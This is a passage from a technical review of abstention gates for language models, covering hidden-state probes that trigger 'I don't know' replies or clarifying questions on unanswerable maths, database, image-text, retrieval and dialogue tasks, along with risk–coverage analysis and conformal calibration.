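A gate is a rule that makes a system abstain, or pushes the model towards abstaining, when a signal passes a threshold. A good gate prevents many answers to unanswerable questions and withholds few correct answers. It should also do better than a prompt that asks the model to abstain, since a prompt needs neither labelled examples nor access to hidden states. Researchers have built gates for maths problems, database queries, text in images and retrieved passages. Most trained and tested their gates on the same kind of question.

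### How reasoning models fail on unsolvable maths

Liu and colleagues gave five reasoning models 1,000 unanswerable problems from SUM. They used their usual instruction to abstain if information was missing and limited each reply to 10,000 tokens. In each reply, the model abstained, invented the missing information and answered, or was still reasoning when it reached the limit.

One problem asks for [(1 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3] − [1 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3)]. The solvable version defines a ⊗ b as a²/b, which gives −2/3. The unanswerable version specifies only that ⊗ combines two nonzero numbers. A response that abstains notes that ⊗ is undefined, while one that invents an answer may treat ⊗ as addition and give 0. In the example of endless reasoning, the model repeatedly wrote "wait" and returned to the sentence about ⊗. Its reasoning mentioned that information might be missing, then moved on to another guess.

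| Model | Abstention | Invented answer | Endless reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Distill Llama 8B | 18% | 29% | 53% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 22% | 23% | 54% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45% | 19% | 36% |
| Qwen3 14B | 52% | 17% | 31% |

To find out whether the models had noticed the flaw, the researchers interrupted the failed replies and asked for an immediate final answer. They interrupted the endless replies at each "wait" and the replies with invented answers at each paragraph break. The models abstained at least once in 53% to 85% of the endless replies and in 19% to 47% of those with invented answers. But "I don't know" made up only 6% to 37% of the interrupted answers, compared with 70% to 87% in replies that ended in abstention. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models often recognise the flaw but are not confident enough to act on it.

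This is weaker evidence of recognition than it seems, because a long reply offers many chances to abstain. If a model said "I don't know" at random 10% of the time, it would do so at least once in 88% of replies that were interrupted 20 times. The researchers report no such test on solvable problems, which would show how often the models abstain without reason. They also asked the models at each stopping point to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and got a correct explanation for 81% to 99% of the problems, but the request itself reveals that the problem has no answer.

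### A probe that interrupts the reasoning

The gate that Liu and colleagues built from their probe works while the model is reasoning:

1. The system divides the reasoning into segments, which end at transitions such as "wait".
2. After each segment, the probe reads the attention output of one layer for every token so far. It gives each token a probability that the problem is unanswerable, and the system averages these.
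3. If the average passes a threshold, the system inserts an instruction into the reasoning. It warns that information may be missing, forbids guessing, and orders the model to stop and write "I don't know" if its reasoning depends on anything undefined.
4. An early exit lets the model finish at this point instead of continuing to reason.

Because of the averaging, one suspicious sentence late in a long reply has little effect. But if the first 200 tokens average 0.5 and the next 100 average 0.9, the overall average is 0.63, which is above the threshold of 0.6 used for SUM. The threshold for UMWP, a set of school maths problems, is 0.5.

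The probe was trained only on SUM, but it also worked on UMWP. Given the complete reasoning, its AUROC was 0.88 to 0.94 on SUM and 0.87 to 0.97 on UMWP. Kamiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with R1 Distill Qwen 7B and got 0.87 and 0.95. The table shows the gate's effect on problems the probe was not trained on.

| Model | Abstention, SUM | Accuracy on answerable problems, SUM | Abstention, UMWP | Accuracy on answerable problems, UMWP |
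|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Distill Llama 8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 62.0% → 60.9% | 30.7% → 54.7% | 77.7% → 77.3% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% | 47.7% → 77.3% | 90.3% → 90.0% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 37.0% → 74.3% | 70.4% → 68.0% | 49.7% → 60.3% | 90.0% → 89.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.2% → 75.3% | 60.9% → 61.6% | 80.0% → 87.3% | 94.3% → 93.7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 66.6% → 65.0% | 82.3% → 92.7% | 94.3% → 92.5% |

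These are large gains over a prompt that already asked for abstention, with little loss of performance on answerable problems. Another language model judged the stated reason correct in 84% to 88% of the abstentions on SUM. The gate also shortened the reasoning. R1 Distill Llama 8B used an average of 5,088 tokens on unanswerable SUM problems without it and 2,419 with it. However, training can achieve at least as much on this kind of problem. Shi and colleagues' reinforcement learning brought a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to 90% abstention on SUM.

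Most of the extra abstentions on SUM replaced endless reasoning rather than invented answers. In R1 Distill Llama 8B, endless reasoning fell from 55% to 23% of replies and invented answers from 28% to 16%. Across the five models, invented answers fell by only 4 to 12 percentage points. The rise in abstention overstates the gain in reliability, because an invented answer can mislead the user, whereas an unfinished reply wastes time. On UMWP, R1 Distill Llama 8B still invented answers to 41% of the unanswerable problems with the gate in place.

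### How much the probe contributes

Liu and colleagues compared the probe with triggers that use only the model's output. At each "wait", the system asks the model for an answer and inserts the instruction if the reply is "I don't know". Stricter versions wait for three such replies in a row or for one given with a confidence above 0.95. Abstention on SUM was as follows:

| Model | Probe | "I don't know" once | Three times in a row | With high confidence |
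|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Distill Llama 8B | 60.9% | 53.1% | 47.9% | 37.0% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 73.9% | 41.6% | 35.7% | 31.2% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 74.3% | 67.3% | 62.3% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.3% | 67.3% | 61.6% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 78.2% | 74.3% | 67.9% | 71.5% |

The probe was the best trigger for every model, and it preserved slightly more accuracy on answerable problems than the simplest output trigger. But in four of the five models, the simplest output trigger achieved 72% to 84% of the probe's gain without any labelled examples. In Qwen3 8B on UMWP, it produced more abstention than the probe (91.3% against 87.3%) but lower accuracy on answerable problems (90.0% against 93.7%). Unlike the probe, it requires the model to write a trial answer at every "wait".

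The inserted instruction matters more than the early exit. Without the early exit, abstention on SUM was still 19 to 29 points higher than in the unmodified models. Without the instruction, abstention was only 9 to 22 points higher than in the unmodified models, and invented answers were 6 to 14 points more common. Stopping a model when its problem looks unanswerable can therefore lead it to invent more answers if it hasn't been told that it may abstain. When the researchers asked R1 Distill Llama 8B for an answer just as the probe fired, it abstained 30% of the time before the instruction and 78% after it.

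All of these ablations keep the probe. None tests a system that inserts the same instruction into every problem, solvable or not. If such a system raised abstention as much without reducing accuracy more, the probe would be unnecessary. The instruction is so strongly worded that it would probably cause some abstention on solvable problems, but how much is unknown.

### Database queries

Some systems use a language model to translate a user's question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The model's prompt contains the question and the schema, a list of the database's tables and columns. If the user asks about revenue and the database has only a column for gross profit, the model may use that column. The query then runs without error but returns the wrong figure. In *LatentRefusal*, Ren, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a gate that decides, before the model writes any SQL,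 whether to abstain.

A missing column is a small detail in a prompt that consists mostly of schema, so it can disappear when a probe averages hidden states over all tokens. Ren and colleagues therefore use a much larger probe, with 19 million parameters. It takes the hidden states of all tokens at one layer of the language model and passes them through four layers of its own. Apart from a rescaling step, each of these performs three additions:

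U = Z + attention(Z)

V = U + MLP(U)

Z′ = V + W_d (SiLU(W_g V) × W_u V)

Z holds the probe's current values for every token, and W_d, W_g and W_u are matrices of learned weights. The first two additions are the same as in an ordinary language-model layer. The third is meant to filter out irrelevant schema. SiLU(z) is z × sigmoid(z), which is close to 0 when z is strongly negative and close to z when z is large and positive. Multiplying by it lets the probe suppress some features and keep others. The probe then averages over the tokens and outputs a probability that the question is answerable. If this probability is below a threshold, the system abstains.

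Ren and colleagues trained a probe for each dataset, using about 300 examples and ten minutes on one GPU. They compared the probes with DeepSeek's chat model, which they asked whether each question was answerable. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

| Dataset | Probe, Llama 3.1 8B | Probe, Qwen3 8B | Prompted DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Enterprise (Chinese business databases) | 99.6 | 98.8 | 97.2 |
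| AMBROSIA (ambiguous database questions) | 80.2 | 80.9 | 70.3 |
| TriageSQL (database questions) | 87.7 | 87.0 | 77.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about passages) | 86.6 | 88.6 | 87.4 |

The paper reports an average of 88.5 for the new probe on both models, against 83.2 for prompting DeepSeek and about 70 for semantic entropy. SAPLMA, an earlier and simpler probe that reads only the last token, averaged 82.9 for Llama and 84.6 for Qwen. The new probe adds about 2 milliseconds to a model pass of about 52 milliseconds, while semantic entropy needs ten passes. The gain over prompting is clear on AMBROSIA and TriageSQL, but on the other two datasets prompting does nearly as well or scores between the two probes. DeepSeek is also a different model from the two probed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of reading hidden states.

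A gate can have a high F1 and still abstain on many answerable questions. On TriageSQL, the best version for Qwen had a recall of 99.8%, a precision of 77.2% and an accuracy of 85.0%. If these figures refer to detecting unanswerable questions, as the paper's label "refusal detection" suggests, about half of the test questions were unanswerable and the gate abstained on about 30% of the answerable ones. At the same error rates, in a workplace where only one question in ten was unanswerable, nearly three quarters of the gate's abstentions would be mistakes.

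It is also unclear how much of the detection happens in the language model. A linear probe scored only 70.4 on TriageSQL, hardly more than a system that always abstains. The large probe scored 87.0 at its best layer and still scored 85.4 at a layer near the start of Qwen3 8B, 32 layers before the end. The language model has done little processing by that layer, so the probe itself may be comparing the question with the schema. A classifier of the same size given only the text would test this, but Ren and colleagues do not report one. The probe can still be useful as a gate, but its accuracy is little evidence of what the language model detects. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that each new domain requires further training.

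### Text in images and video

Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, work with models that answer questions about text in images and video, such as the speed limit on a road sign. Most of these questions have answers, and the probe learns to predict whether the model has misread the text. It reads the model's internal activity while the answer is being written, so the system withholds a finished answer instead of preventing one. The researchers call the approach Latent Representation Probing and tried three designs:

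- The concatenated probe joins the hidden states, or the attention weights, of all layers into one long input for a single small network.
- The visual probe uses only how much attention each layer pays to the image.
- The ensemble trains one probe per layer, and the five most accurate ones vote.

The main measure is abstention accuracy, the share of questions on which the system either gives a correct answer or withholds a wrong one. The ensemble on hidden states did best overall, averaging 0.750 for Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 0.727 for Gemma 3 12B over four datasets. The best alternative for Qwen was a copy of the model fine-tuned to judge answers (0.722), and for Gemma it was agreement among five sampled answers (0.714). The paper reports a 7.6% improvement over the best baseline, but its results table implies a gain of 4.4 percentage points, or about 6%, with the ensemble averaging 0.739 over both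 models and the fine-tuned judge 0.694. Prompting the models to say "I don't know" when uncertain had almost no effect, because they rarely followed the instruction.

Yao and colleagues also describe their method as the only one that works on video. In Qwen, the ensemble scored 0.738 on video, while the fine-tuned judge withheld nearly every answer and scored 0.634. In Gemma, the ensemble scored 0.647 and agreement among samples scored 0.608, so the claim is too strong for that model.

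To test whether the probes detect uncertainty in general, the researchers covered text with white boxes, blurred images, asked about text that wasn't there, or started the model's reply with an expression of doubt. Probes trained on ordinary images averaged 0.825 on these cases. But if the changes make most answers wrong, a probe that always abstained would also score well.

The ensembles worked much less well on datasets they were not trained on. An ensemble trained for Qwen on charts, maps and web pages averaged 0.537 on the other three datasets, compared with 0.680 for agreement among samples. Training on the largest and most varied dataset helped, and the ensemble then beat agreement among samples in Qwen (0.668 against 0.631) but not in Gemma (0.672 against 0.694).

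In image datasets, the image alone can also reveal whether a question is answerable. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examines TUBench, whose creators made questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells. A probe given the image but not the question classified more than 99% of one type of question correctly, presumably by detecting the blanks.

### Retrieved passages and medical questions

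In retrieval-based question answering, a search system supplies passages and the model answers from them. Chen and colleagues built a gate that checks whether the passages are sufficient before the answering model runs. It adds up three scores. The first measures whether the passages cover every part of the question, the second measures whether any passage contains a likely answer, and the third comes from their hidden-state direction in a small model. Because the gate uses the small model's hidden states, it also works when the answering model's are inaccessible.

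The complete gate ranked the sufficient passage above the insufficient one in 84% of pairs. The direction alone did so in 74%, and the other two scores without it did so in 82%, so hidden states added only about 2 points. GPT-6 Luna, when asked directly, reached 78%. It gave the same yes-or-no verdict to both passages in many pairs, and each tie counted as half right, so a finer scale might have raised its score.

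Ranking pairs is easier than deciding about single questions. Chen and colleagues placed the gate in front of the twelve models they had told to abstain. The models then answered 51% of the insufficient cases, down from 64%, and 78% of the sufficient cases, down from 86%. The gate thus stopped about a fifth of the unwanted answers and a tenth of the wanted ones. It takes 36.5 milliseconds per question and saved 13% of the time spent generating answers.

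Even a perfect check for sufficiency would miss some errors. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) edited passages to support a wrong answer. Three small models that abstained reliably when evidence was missing still answered 41.6% of the questions with misleading passages, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. A gate like Chen and colleagues' would probably let these questions through, because the passages do contain an answer.

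A probe used to trigger abstention would have many errors to catch in medicine. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B had the option to abstain on questions from AMBOSS, a medical question bank. It answered 54% of them correctly and abstained on only 1.4%. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) proposes using votes from several models instead of hidden states. When the models agree, the system checks whether their reasons support one another and searches for evidence against the answer. It answers only where it can guarantee a limit on the error rate among the answers it gives. Neither study shows how a hidden-state probe would perform on the same questions.

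### A gate with no examples from the target domain

Kamiński and colleagues tested what happens when the developer has no labelled questions from the domain in which the gate will work. As in their transfer tests, the probe for each kind of question learned only from the other two. They converted its raw score s into a probability with

p = sigmoid(a·s + b)

and chose a and b with held-out examples from the training domains. If p exceeded 0.5, the system replaced the model's reply with a fixed abstention. They compared this gate with the unmodified model and with a one-line prompt that told the model to abstain when it could not answer. The test set had 2,368 questions from SUM, UMWP, SQuAD 2.0 and SelfAware, half of them unanswerable. The table shows the share of questions on which the system did the right thing, either abstaining or giving the correct answer.

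| Model | Unmodified | Gate | Abstain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.378 | 0.589 | 0.636 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.378 | 0.525 | 0.611 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.427 | 0.609 | 0.663 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.315 | 0.515 | 0.582 |

The gate scored 0.15 to 0.21 higher than the unmodified models but 0.05 to 0.09 lower than the prompt. The first comparison makes the gate look better than it is, because abstaining on every question would score 0.50 on this test set, which is also higher than any of the unmodified models and nearly as high as the gate in Granite and Ministral.

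The threshold explains most of the problem. In Qwen and Granite, the two models that the researchers analysed further, 94% to 99% of the maths problems scored above the threshold and triggered the gate, but none of the SQuAD questions did. Within each dataset, the probe still ranked unanswerable questions above answerable ones more often than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. Over the whole test set, the gate made Qwen abstain on 86% of unanswerable questions and 64% of answerable ones.

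No single threshold can correct this, because the maths problems need a higher one and the SQuAD questions a lower one. With a threshold of 0.9, Qwen abstained on 48% of answerable questions and its score rose to 0.603, still below the prompt's 0.636. Granite did best with a threshold of 0.2 to 0.3 but reached only 0.549. A separate threshold for each domain might work better, since Lavi and colleagues fixed most of their transfer failures that way. But this would require labelled examples from each domain, which this gate was designed to do without.

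A prompt avoids the problem because the model itself judges each question, but it depends on how well the model can express that judgement. When Wagner asked models whether they knew the answer to a question, their replies separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.88 in Gemma 2 2B but only 0.61 to 0.66 in Qwen models. A gate may therefore be more useful in models that respond poorly to such prompts. Kamiński and colleagues advise against using their own gates as a safeguard because simple prompts did better.

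### Gains and costs across domains

The gains in the table below cannot be ranked against one another. Liu and colleagues count abstentions on unanswerable problems only, while an F1 score also depends on the mix of questions. Yao and colleagues measure whether the system withholds wrong answers, mostly to answerable questions. The baselines also differ, because the models of Liu and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues already had instructions to abstain, whereas Kamiński and colleagues' unmodified models did not. The downsides are only partly comparable, because a fall in accuracy does not count abstentions on questions that the model would have got wrong anyway.

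| Gate | Domain | Labelled training data | Baseline | Gain | Cost to answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Maths (SUM) | 2,000 pairs from the same dataset | Same model, prompted to abstain | 24 to 53 points more abstention | Accuracy changes by −2.5 to +0.7 points |
| Ren and colleagues | Database queries and passages | About 300 examples per dataset | DeepSeek, prompted | 5.3 points of F1 on average | About 30% of answerable questions withheld on TriageSQL, if F1 refers to unanswerable ones |
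| Yao and colleagues | Text in images and video | 60% of each dataset | Best alternative for each model | 1.3 and 2.8 points of abstention accuracy | 19% to 37% of withheld answers were correct |
| Chen and colleagues | Retrieved passages | Up to 13,600 examples, none from the tested dataset | Twelve models, prompted to abstain | 12.5 points fewer answers without sufficient evidence | 7.8 points fewer answers with sufficient evidence |
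| Kamiński and colleagues | Maths, passages, known unknowns | Other domains only | Unmodified model; abstain prompt | 15 to 21 points more correct behaviour than the unmodified model; 5 to 9 points less than the prompt | 59% and 64% of answerable questions withheld in the two models analysed |

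## Can the signal tell a model when to ask for missing details?

When a question omits a detail, such as the weight of the dog that needs prednisone, the user can usually supply it, so a clarifying question is more useful than "I don't know". Once the owner gives the weight, the question becomes answerable. Because answerability can change with every message, a signal that triggers clarifying questions has to switch off when the user has said enough. Otherwise, the model will keep asking for details it doesn't need.

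### How often models ask

In *CLAM*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) made trivia questions ambiguous by removing a name, so that "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" They showed two early OpenAI models a few labelled examples and measured how likely each model was to call a new question ambiguous. If a model classified the question as ambiguous, a second prompt made it write a clarifying question. A language model that had seen the original question played the user and answered the clarifying question. A correct final answer scored 0.8 instead of 1 if the clarifying question was unnecessary.

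This procedure made the models much more accurate on a mix of ambiguous and clear questions. Telling them to ask when a question was ambiguous helped only slightly, because they rarely asked, even though they could identify ambiguous questions when prompted to.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) describes the same gap in later models and finds that they ask even less when the prompt includes retrieved passages. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions of office tasks with information missing, and could question the user at any time. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Training may be one cause. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) points out that grading a single reply gives a clarifying question no credit for the better answer it makes possible later.

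### Signals of ambiguous wording

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, looked for an internal signal of ambiguity in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They paired ambiguous questions with clearer versions, for example by adding "in Russia" to "Who was the president in 1989?" Linear probes on the hidden states, averaged over all tokens of a question, classified 91% to 97% of the questions correctly. A few positions in the hidden state, which they call neurons, contained most of the signal: one in Mistral 7B, one in Gemma 7B and three in Llama 3.1 8B. The same neurons stood out on both datasets.

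However, the clearer version of a question is usually longer, and averaging a neuron's values across tokens can turn length into a signal. In many language models, a few neurons have a huge value at the first token, whatever the text. If that value is 300 and the values at the other tokens are near 0, the average is about 30 for a question of 10 tokens and about 20 for one of 15. Such a signal would appear in early layers and in very few neurons, which is what Zhang and colleagues found. They compared their probes with prompting and an entropy-based method, but neither comparison would show whether the probes rely on length.

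Steering these few neurons made the models abstain on 12% to 52% of the ambiguous questions they had previously answered. Steering the whole hidden state raised this to between 54% and 93%. The steering direction came from comparing clear questions with ambiguous ones on which the model abstained, so it may represent a tendency to abstain as well as ambiguity.

In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026) computed directions from ambiguous sentences and clearer rewrites of them. Steering models along these directions changed their judgements of the ambiguous sentences slightly more than their judgements of the rewrites.

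Steering can also make a model report an ambiguity that isn't there. Without steering, a model reported no ambiguity in a question about the current Dalai Lama's birth year. With the ambiguity direction added, it called the phrase slightly ambiguous because several people have held the title, although "current" specifies which one the user means. The clarifying question that Itai and colleagues obtained by steering may have arisen the same way.

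### A benchmark of unfinished conversations

Kamiński and colleagues tested whether hidden states show that a conversation has become answerable. Their benchmark has 423 conversations in which the user reveals a task one detail at a time, in random order. The tasks are school maths problems, short Python functions and sentences to write from a set of facts. Each point where the model is due to reply counts as one conversation state, for a total of 1,661. A state is underspecified until the user has revealed every essential detail, and answerable from then on.

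Suppose a user wants to know the cost of hiring a van. In the first message, the user says that the hire is for three days, and in the second, that there is a £15 cleaning charge. The question is underspecified after each of these messages because the daily rate is missing. The third message gives the rate as £40, so the label changes to answerable, with a total of 3 × £40 + £15 = £135. In a fourth message, the user says that the van is white, and the label stays the same. About a fifth of the conversations contain all the essential details before the last message, so a detector can't just wait for the end.

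The labels make some errors unavoidable. If the cleaning charge comes third, after the length of the hire and the rate, the second state counts as underspecified, even though £120 looks like a complete answer and the model has no sign that a charge is still to come. Eight of the researchers also checked the labels and found that some supposedly essential details only confirmed what anyone would assume. After repairs and removals, 423 of the 504 conversations remained.

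### Detecting when the user has said enough

The team first applied probes trained on single questions to the dialogue states of four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Such probes transfer well between datasets whose questions are unanswerable for the same reason, but they failed here. In three of the four models, their AUROC was 0.20 to 0.55 at the middle and late layers, where they normally work best. The probes also marked 74% to 98% of conversations as complete too early, with an average error of 1.3 to 2.3 messages. A model gated by them would stop asking about the van after the first or second message.

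Probes trained on other conversations from the benchmark reached an AUROC of 0.925 to 0.935. Much of this could come from position, because later states are more often answerable. The fraction of the conversation that has passed gives 0.934 on its own. When the researchers compared only states with the same message number, the probes averaged 0.79 to 0.81 from the second to the fourth message, and a TF-IDF classifier that saw only the user's messages scored 0.79. The hidden states do contain the information, but the probes extracted almost nothing beyond what word frequencies provide.

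### Asking when the probe fires

For their dialogue gate, Kamiński and colleagues used probes trained on conversations other than the one being tested. When the estimated probability that the state was underspecified was at least 0.5, an added instruction made the model ask about the most important missing detail. As in CLAM, a simulated user replied. GPT-5.6 Terra chose the hidden detail that answered the question, and the user sent it word for word. If none fitted, the user replied that there were no further details.

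In one conversation about a muffin sale, the user has baked six trays. The probability is 0.995, so Qwen3.5 9B asks how many muffins are on each tray, and the user says 12. The probability is then 0.79, so the gate fires again, and the model asks for the price, which is $2 per muffin. The probability falls to 0.35, and the model calculates revenue of $144. The user then says that a quarter of the muffins are for donation, and the model corrects the total to $108.

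The gate fired on 68% to 90% of the underspecified states. When it fired, an essential detail was missing 74% to 88% of the time, compared with about 57% for a gate that fired equally often at random moments. The table shows how often the conversation ended with a correct result.

| Method | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 76% | 60% | 51% | 81% |
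| Prompt to ask when unsure | 76% | 81% | 46% | 77% |
| User's messages restated before the final answer | 84% | 83% | 63% | 86% |
| Probe gate | 69% | 68% | 58% | 85% |
| Gate with the true labels | 72% | 68% | 66% | 86% |
| Gate that fires at random | 51% | 54% | 30% | 58% |
| Gate that asks until nothing is hidden | 82% | 72% | 75% | 92% |

The probe gate scored 8 percentage points higher than the unmodified model in Granite and Gemma and 7 points lower in Qwen, and made no significant difference in Ministral. Restating the user's messages, which requires no probe, beat the gate by 14 points in Qwen and Granite and did at least as well in the other two models.

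A more accurate probe would not improve success much. The gate that uses the true labels makes the model ask exactly when an essential detail is missing, yet success with it was at most 8 points higher than with the probe gate. In Qwen, the true-label gate still did worse than the unmodified model. Failing to detect a missing detail did little harm, because the model usually revised its premature answer when the remaining details arrived, as in the muffin example.

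This result depends on a simulated user who eventually reveals every detail, whether or not the model asks. A real user might accept the $144 and leave. The probe gate cut the rate of premature answers from 98% to 43% in Qwen and from 94% to 23% in Gemma, but a score based only on the end of the conversation reflects little of that improvement.

In every model, the gate that kept the model asking until no details were hidden did better than the gate that used the true labels. No real system could use the first gate, because it requires knowing how many details the user has yet to give, but the result suggests that more persistent questioning can help.

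### Choosing what to ask and using the reply

In 62% to 77% of the conversations with the probe gate, the model asked at least one question that the hidden details could not answer. It may have asked some of these questions when the user had nothing left to reveal, but choosing a useful question is also difficult.

Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, tested this ability on problems that lack exactly one value. The school maths problems that Tsvilodub and colleagues used for training come from this benchmark. Each problem has variables, constraints that relate them, some known values and a target to solve for. For example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now:

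y = x₀ − x₁, with x₁ = 1

The model has to pick a useful question from a list. Asking for x₀, the number she started with, is enough to find y. Asking for x₁ is useless because its value is already known.

OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the best models tested, succeeded on 91% of the maths word problems but only 50% of the logic puzzles and 42% of the planning problems about stacking blocks. No model scored above 50% on the logic or planning problems. When the researchers kept only the logic puzzles that a model could solve with the missing value restored, its score hardly changed. This suggests that solving a problem and identifying its missing information are separate abilities. But the filter was lenient, because the model had to solve only one completed version of each puzzle, and each version had a true-or-false answer.

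These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Some later models are good at identifying what is unclear but still fail to reach the right answer. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 173 ambiguous questions about company accounts. One asks for Meta's operating income, which was $46.75 billion for the whole company and $62.87 billion for its Family of Apps division. GPT-5 asked for clarification in 99% of cases and targeted the right kind of ambiguity 86% of the time, but answered only 20% of the questions correctly. When the researchers told it which reading the user intended, it answered 95% correctly. The format may explain part of the gap, because the simulated user could reply only "yes", "no" or "I don't know". People tested under these conditions scored 30% on a sample of 50 questions.

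In longer tasks, missing details may not be the main problem. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), nine models carried out website tasks for simulated users, who rephrased each original request. Only 24% of the models' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting changed task completion from 43% to 42%. When a rephrased request led to a worse result than the original, 60% of cases involved a stated requirement that the model tried to meet but got wrong. Only 17% were due solely to requirements the user never mentioned.

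Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026), in *What Am I Missing?*, used hidden states to decide when to ask and what to ask. While a model worked on a maths problem, it drafted several questions. A probe used the hidden states before and after each question to predict the chance of a correct final answer. If the lowest prediction was 0.6 or less, the model sent the question with the highest prediction to a teacher model and rewrote the current step using the reply. The probe predicted success reasonably well, but the exchanges ruined correct solutions as often as they fixed wrong ones. In most tests, the teacher was a copy of the same model with the same information, so it could not supply missing details.

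Training can improve a model's decision to ask without access to its hidden states. The trained agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and it decided correctly whether to ask on 84% of vague and complete instructions combined. After Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on examples of questions about the right kind of ambiguity, it targeted that ambiguity 69% of the time, up from 25%.

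## Could an internal signal make abstention reliable?

Abstention is reliable if it keeps the rate of wrong answers below a stated limit without much over-abstention, even on questions unlike those in the training set. A probe for unanswerable questions can't ensure this alone, because models also give wrong answers to answerable questions.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Under Kalai and colleagues' penalty rule, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c points. If p is the probability of being right, answering beats abstaining when p − c(1 − p) is above 0, which means

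p > c/(1 + c)

The threshold is 0.75 for c = 3 and 0.5 for c = 1.

A probe for unanswerable questions does not estimate p. If u is the probability that a question has no answer, and a is the probability that the model answers correctly when there is one, then

p = (1 − u) × a

Suppose the probe gives u = 0.02 for a question about the date of an obscure battle, and the model gets such dates right 60% of the time (a = 0.6). Then p is 0.98 × 0.6, or about 0.59. With c = 3, the system should abstain, even though the question almost certainly has an answer. Changing the probe's threshold doesn't fix this, because the risk comes from a, which the probe doesn't measure.

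### When most questions have answers

Unanswerable questions often make up half of a test set but are rare in real use. If 50 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable, a gate with 90% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate abstains on 45 of them and on 95 of the 950 answerable ones. Only 32% of its abstentions are on unanswerable questions.

The probe's probabilities shift in the same way. If the probe was trained on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, an output of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a question is unanswerable. Where answerable questions outnumber unanswerable ones by 19 to 1, the same output means odds of 9 to 19, a probability of 0.32.

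Some false alarms still prevent wrong answers, because the model gets some answerable questions wrong. The next table assumes that the model answers every question the gate lets through and would be right on 80% of answerable questions, whether or not the gate flags them.

| | No gate | This gate | Perfect gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 760 | 684 | 760 |
| Wrong answers | 240 | 176 | 190 |
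| Abstentions | 0 | 140 | 50 |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 24.0% | 20.5% | 20.0% |
| Total score with c = 1 | 520 | 508 | 570 |
| Total score with c = 3 | 40 | 156 | 190 |

The gate raises the score if an error loses 3 points but lowers it slightly if an error loses 1. The model would have answered 76 of the 140 flagged questions correctly, or 54%. Under the decision rule, answering is worthwhile only above 75% accuracy with the 3-point penalty and above 50% with the 1-point penalty.

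Even with a perfect gate, one in five of the system's answers is wrong, because most errors are on answerable questions. Reducing errors further requires a signal that predicts whether an answer will be correct.

### Risk and coverage

A risk–coverage curve shows how many errors remain as a system answers more questions. Researchers sort the answers from least to most risky according to some score, then loosen the threshold one answer at a time. Coverage is the share of questions answered, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. With five questions, the curve might run as follows:

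| Answer added | Coverage | Wrong, out of answers given | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Right | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong | 60% | 33% | 20% |
| Right | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| Wrong | 100% | 40% | 40% |

A score can have a good AUROC and still fail when the error rate must be kept low. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues found this with semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among sampled answers, in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026). On trivia questions, many of Qwen3 4B's wrong answers had an entropy of 0, and so did many of its correct ones, so no entropy threshold can separate them. A probe trained on hidden states from the prompt to predict correctness gave them different scores.

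The better signal varied by model. On the same trivia set, semantic entropy had the higher AUROC for Llama 3.2 3B (0.88 against 0.81), and the probe had the higher AUROC for Qwen3 4B (0.89 against 0.84). Combining the probe with an entropy score improved most results across four models and three datasets. On biomedical questions, Ministral 8B could reach 15% risk without abstaining on nearly everything when it used the combined scores, but not when it used entropy alone. The gains were least dependable on the hardest medical questions, where the models were often wrong.

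### Conformal calibration

Phillips and colleagues chose the loosest threshold that met a target error rate on held-out questions. Such a threshold may miss the target on new ones. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, reports that heuristic abstention rules missed their targets in 7.5% to 12.5% of settings. Conformal risk control adds a guarantee:

1. Fix the model and the score, and choose a limit α on wrong answers.
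2. Collect n questions like those the system will face. Let the model answer each one, and grade the answers.
3. For each possible threshold, count the wrong answers that would get through. Call this number W.
4. Choose the loosest threshold for which (W + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α.
5. On new questions, give the answer only if its score passes this threshold.

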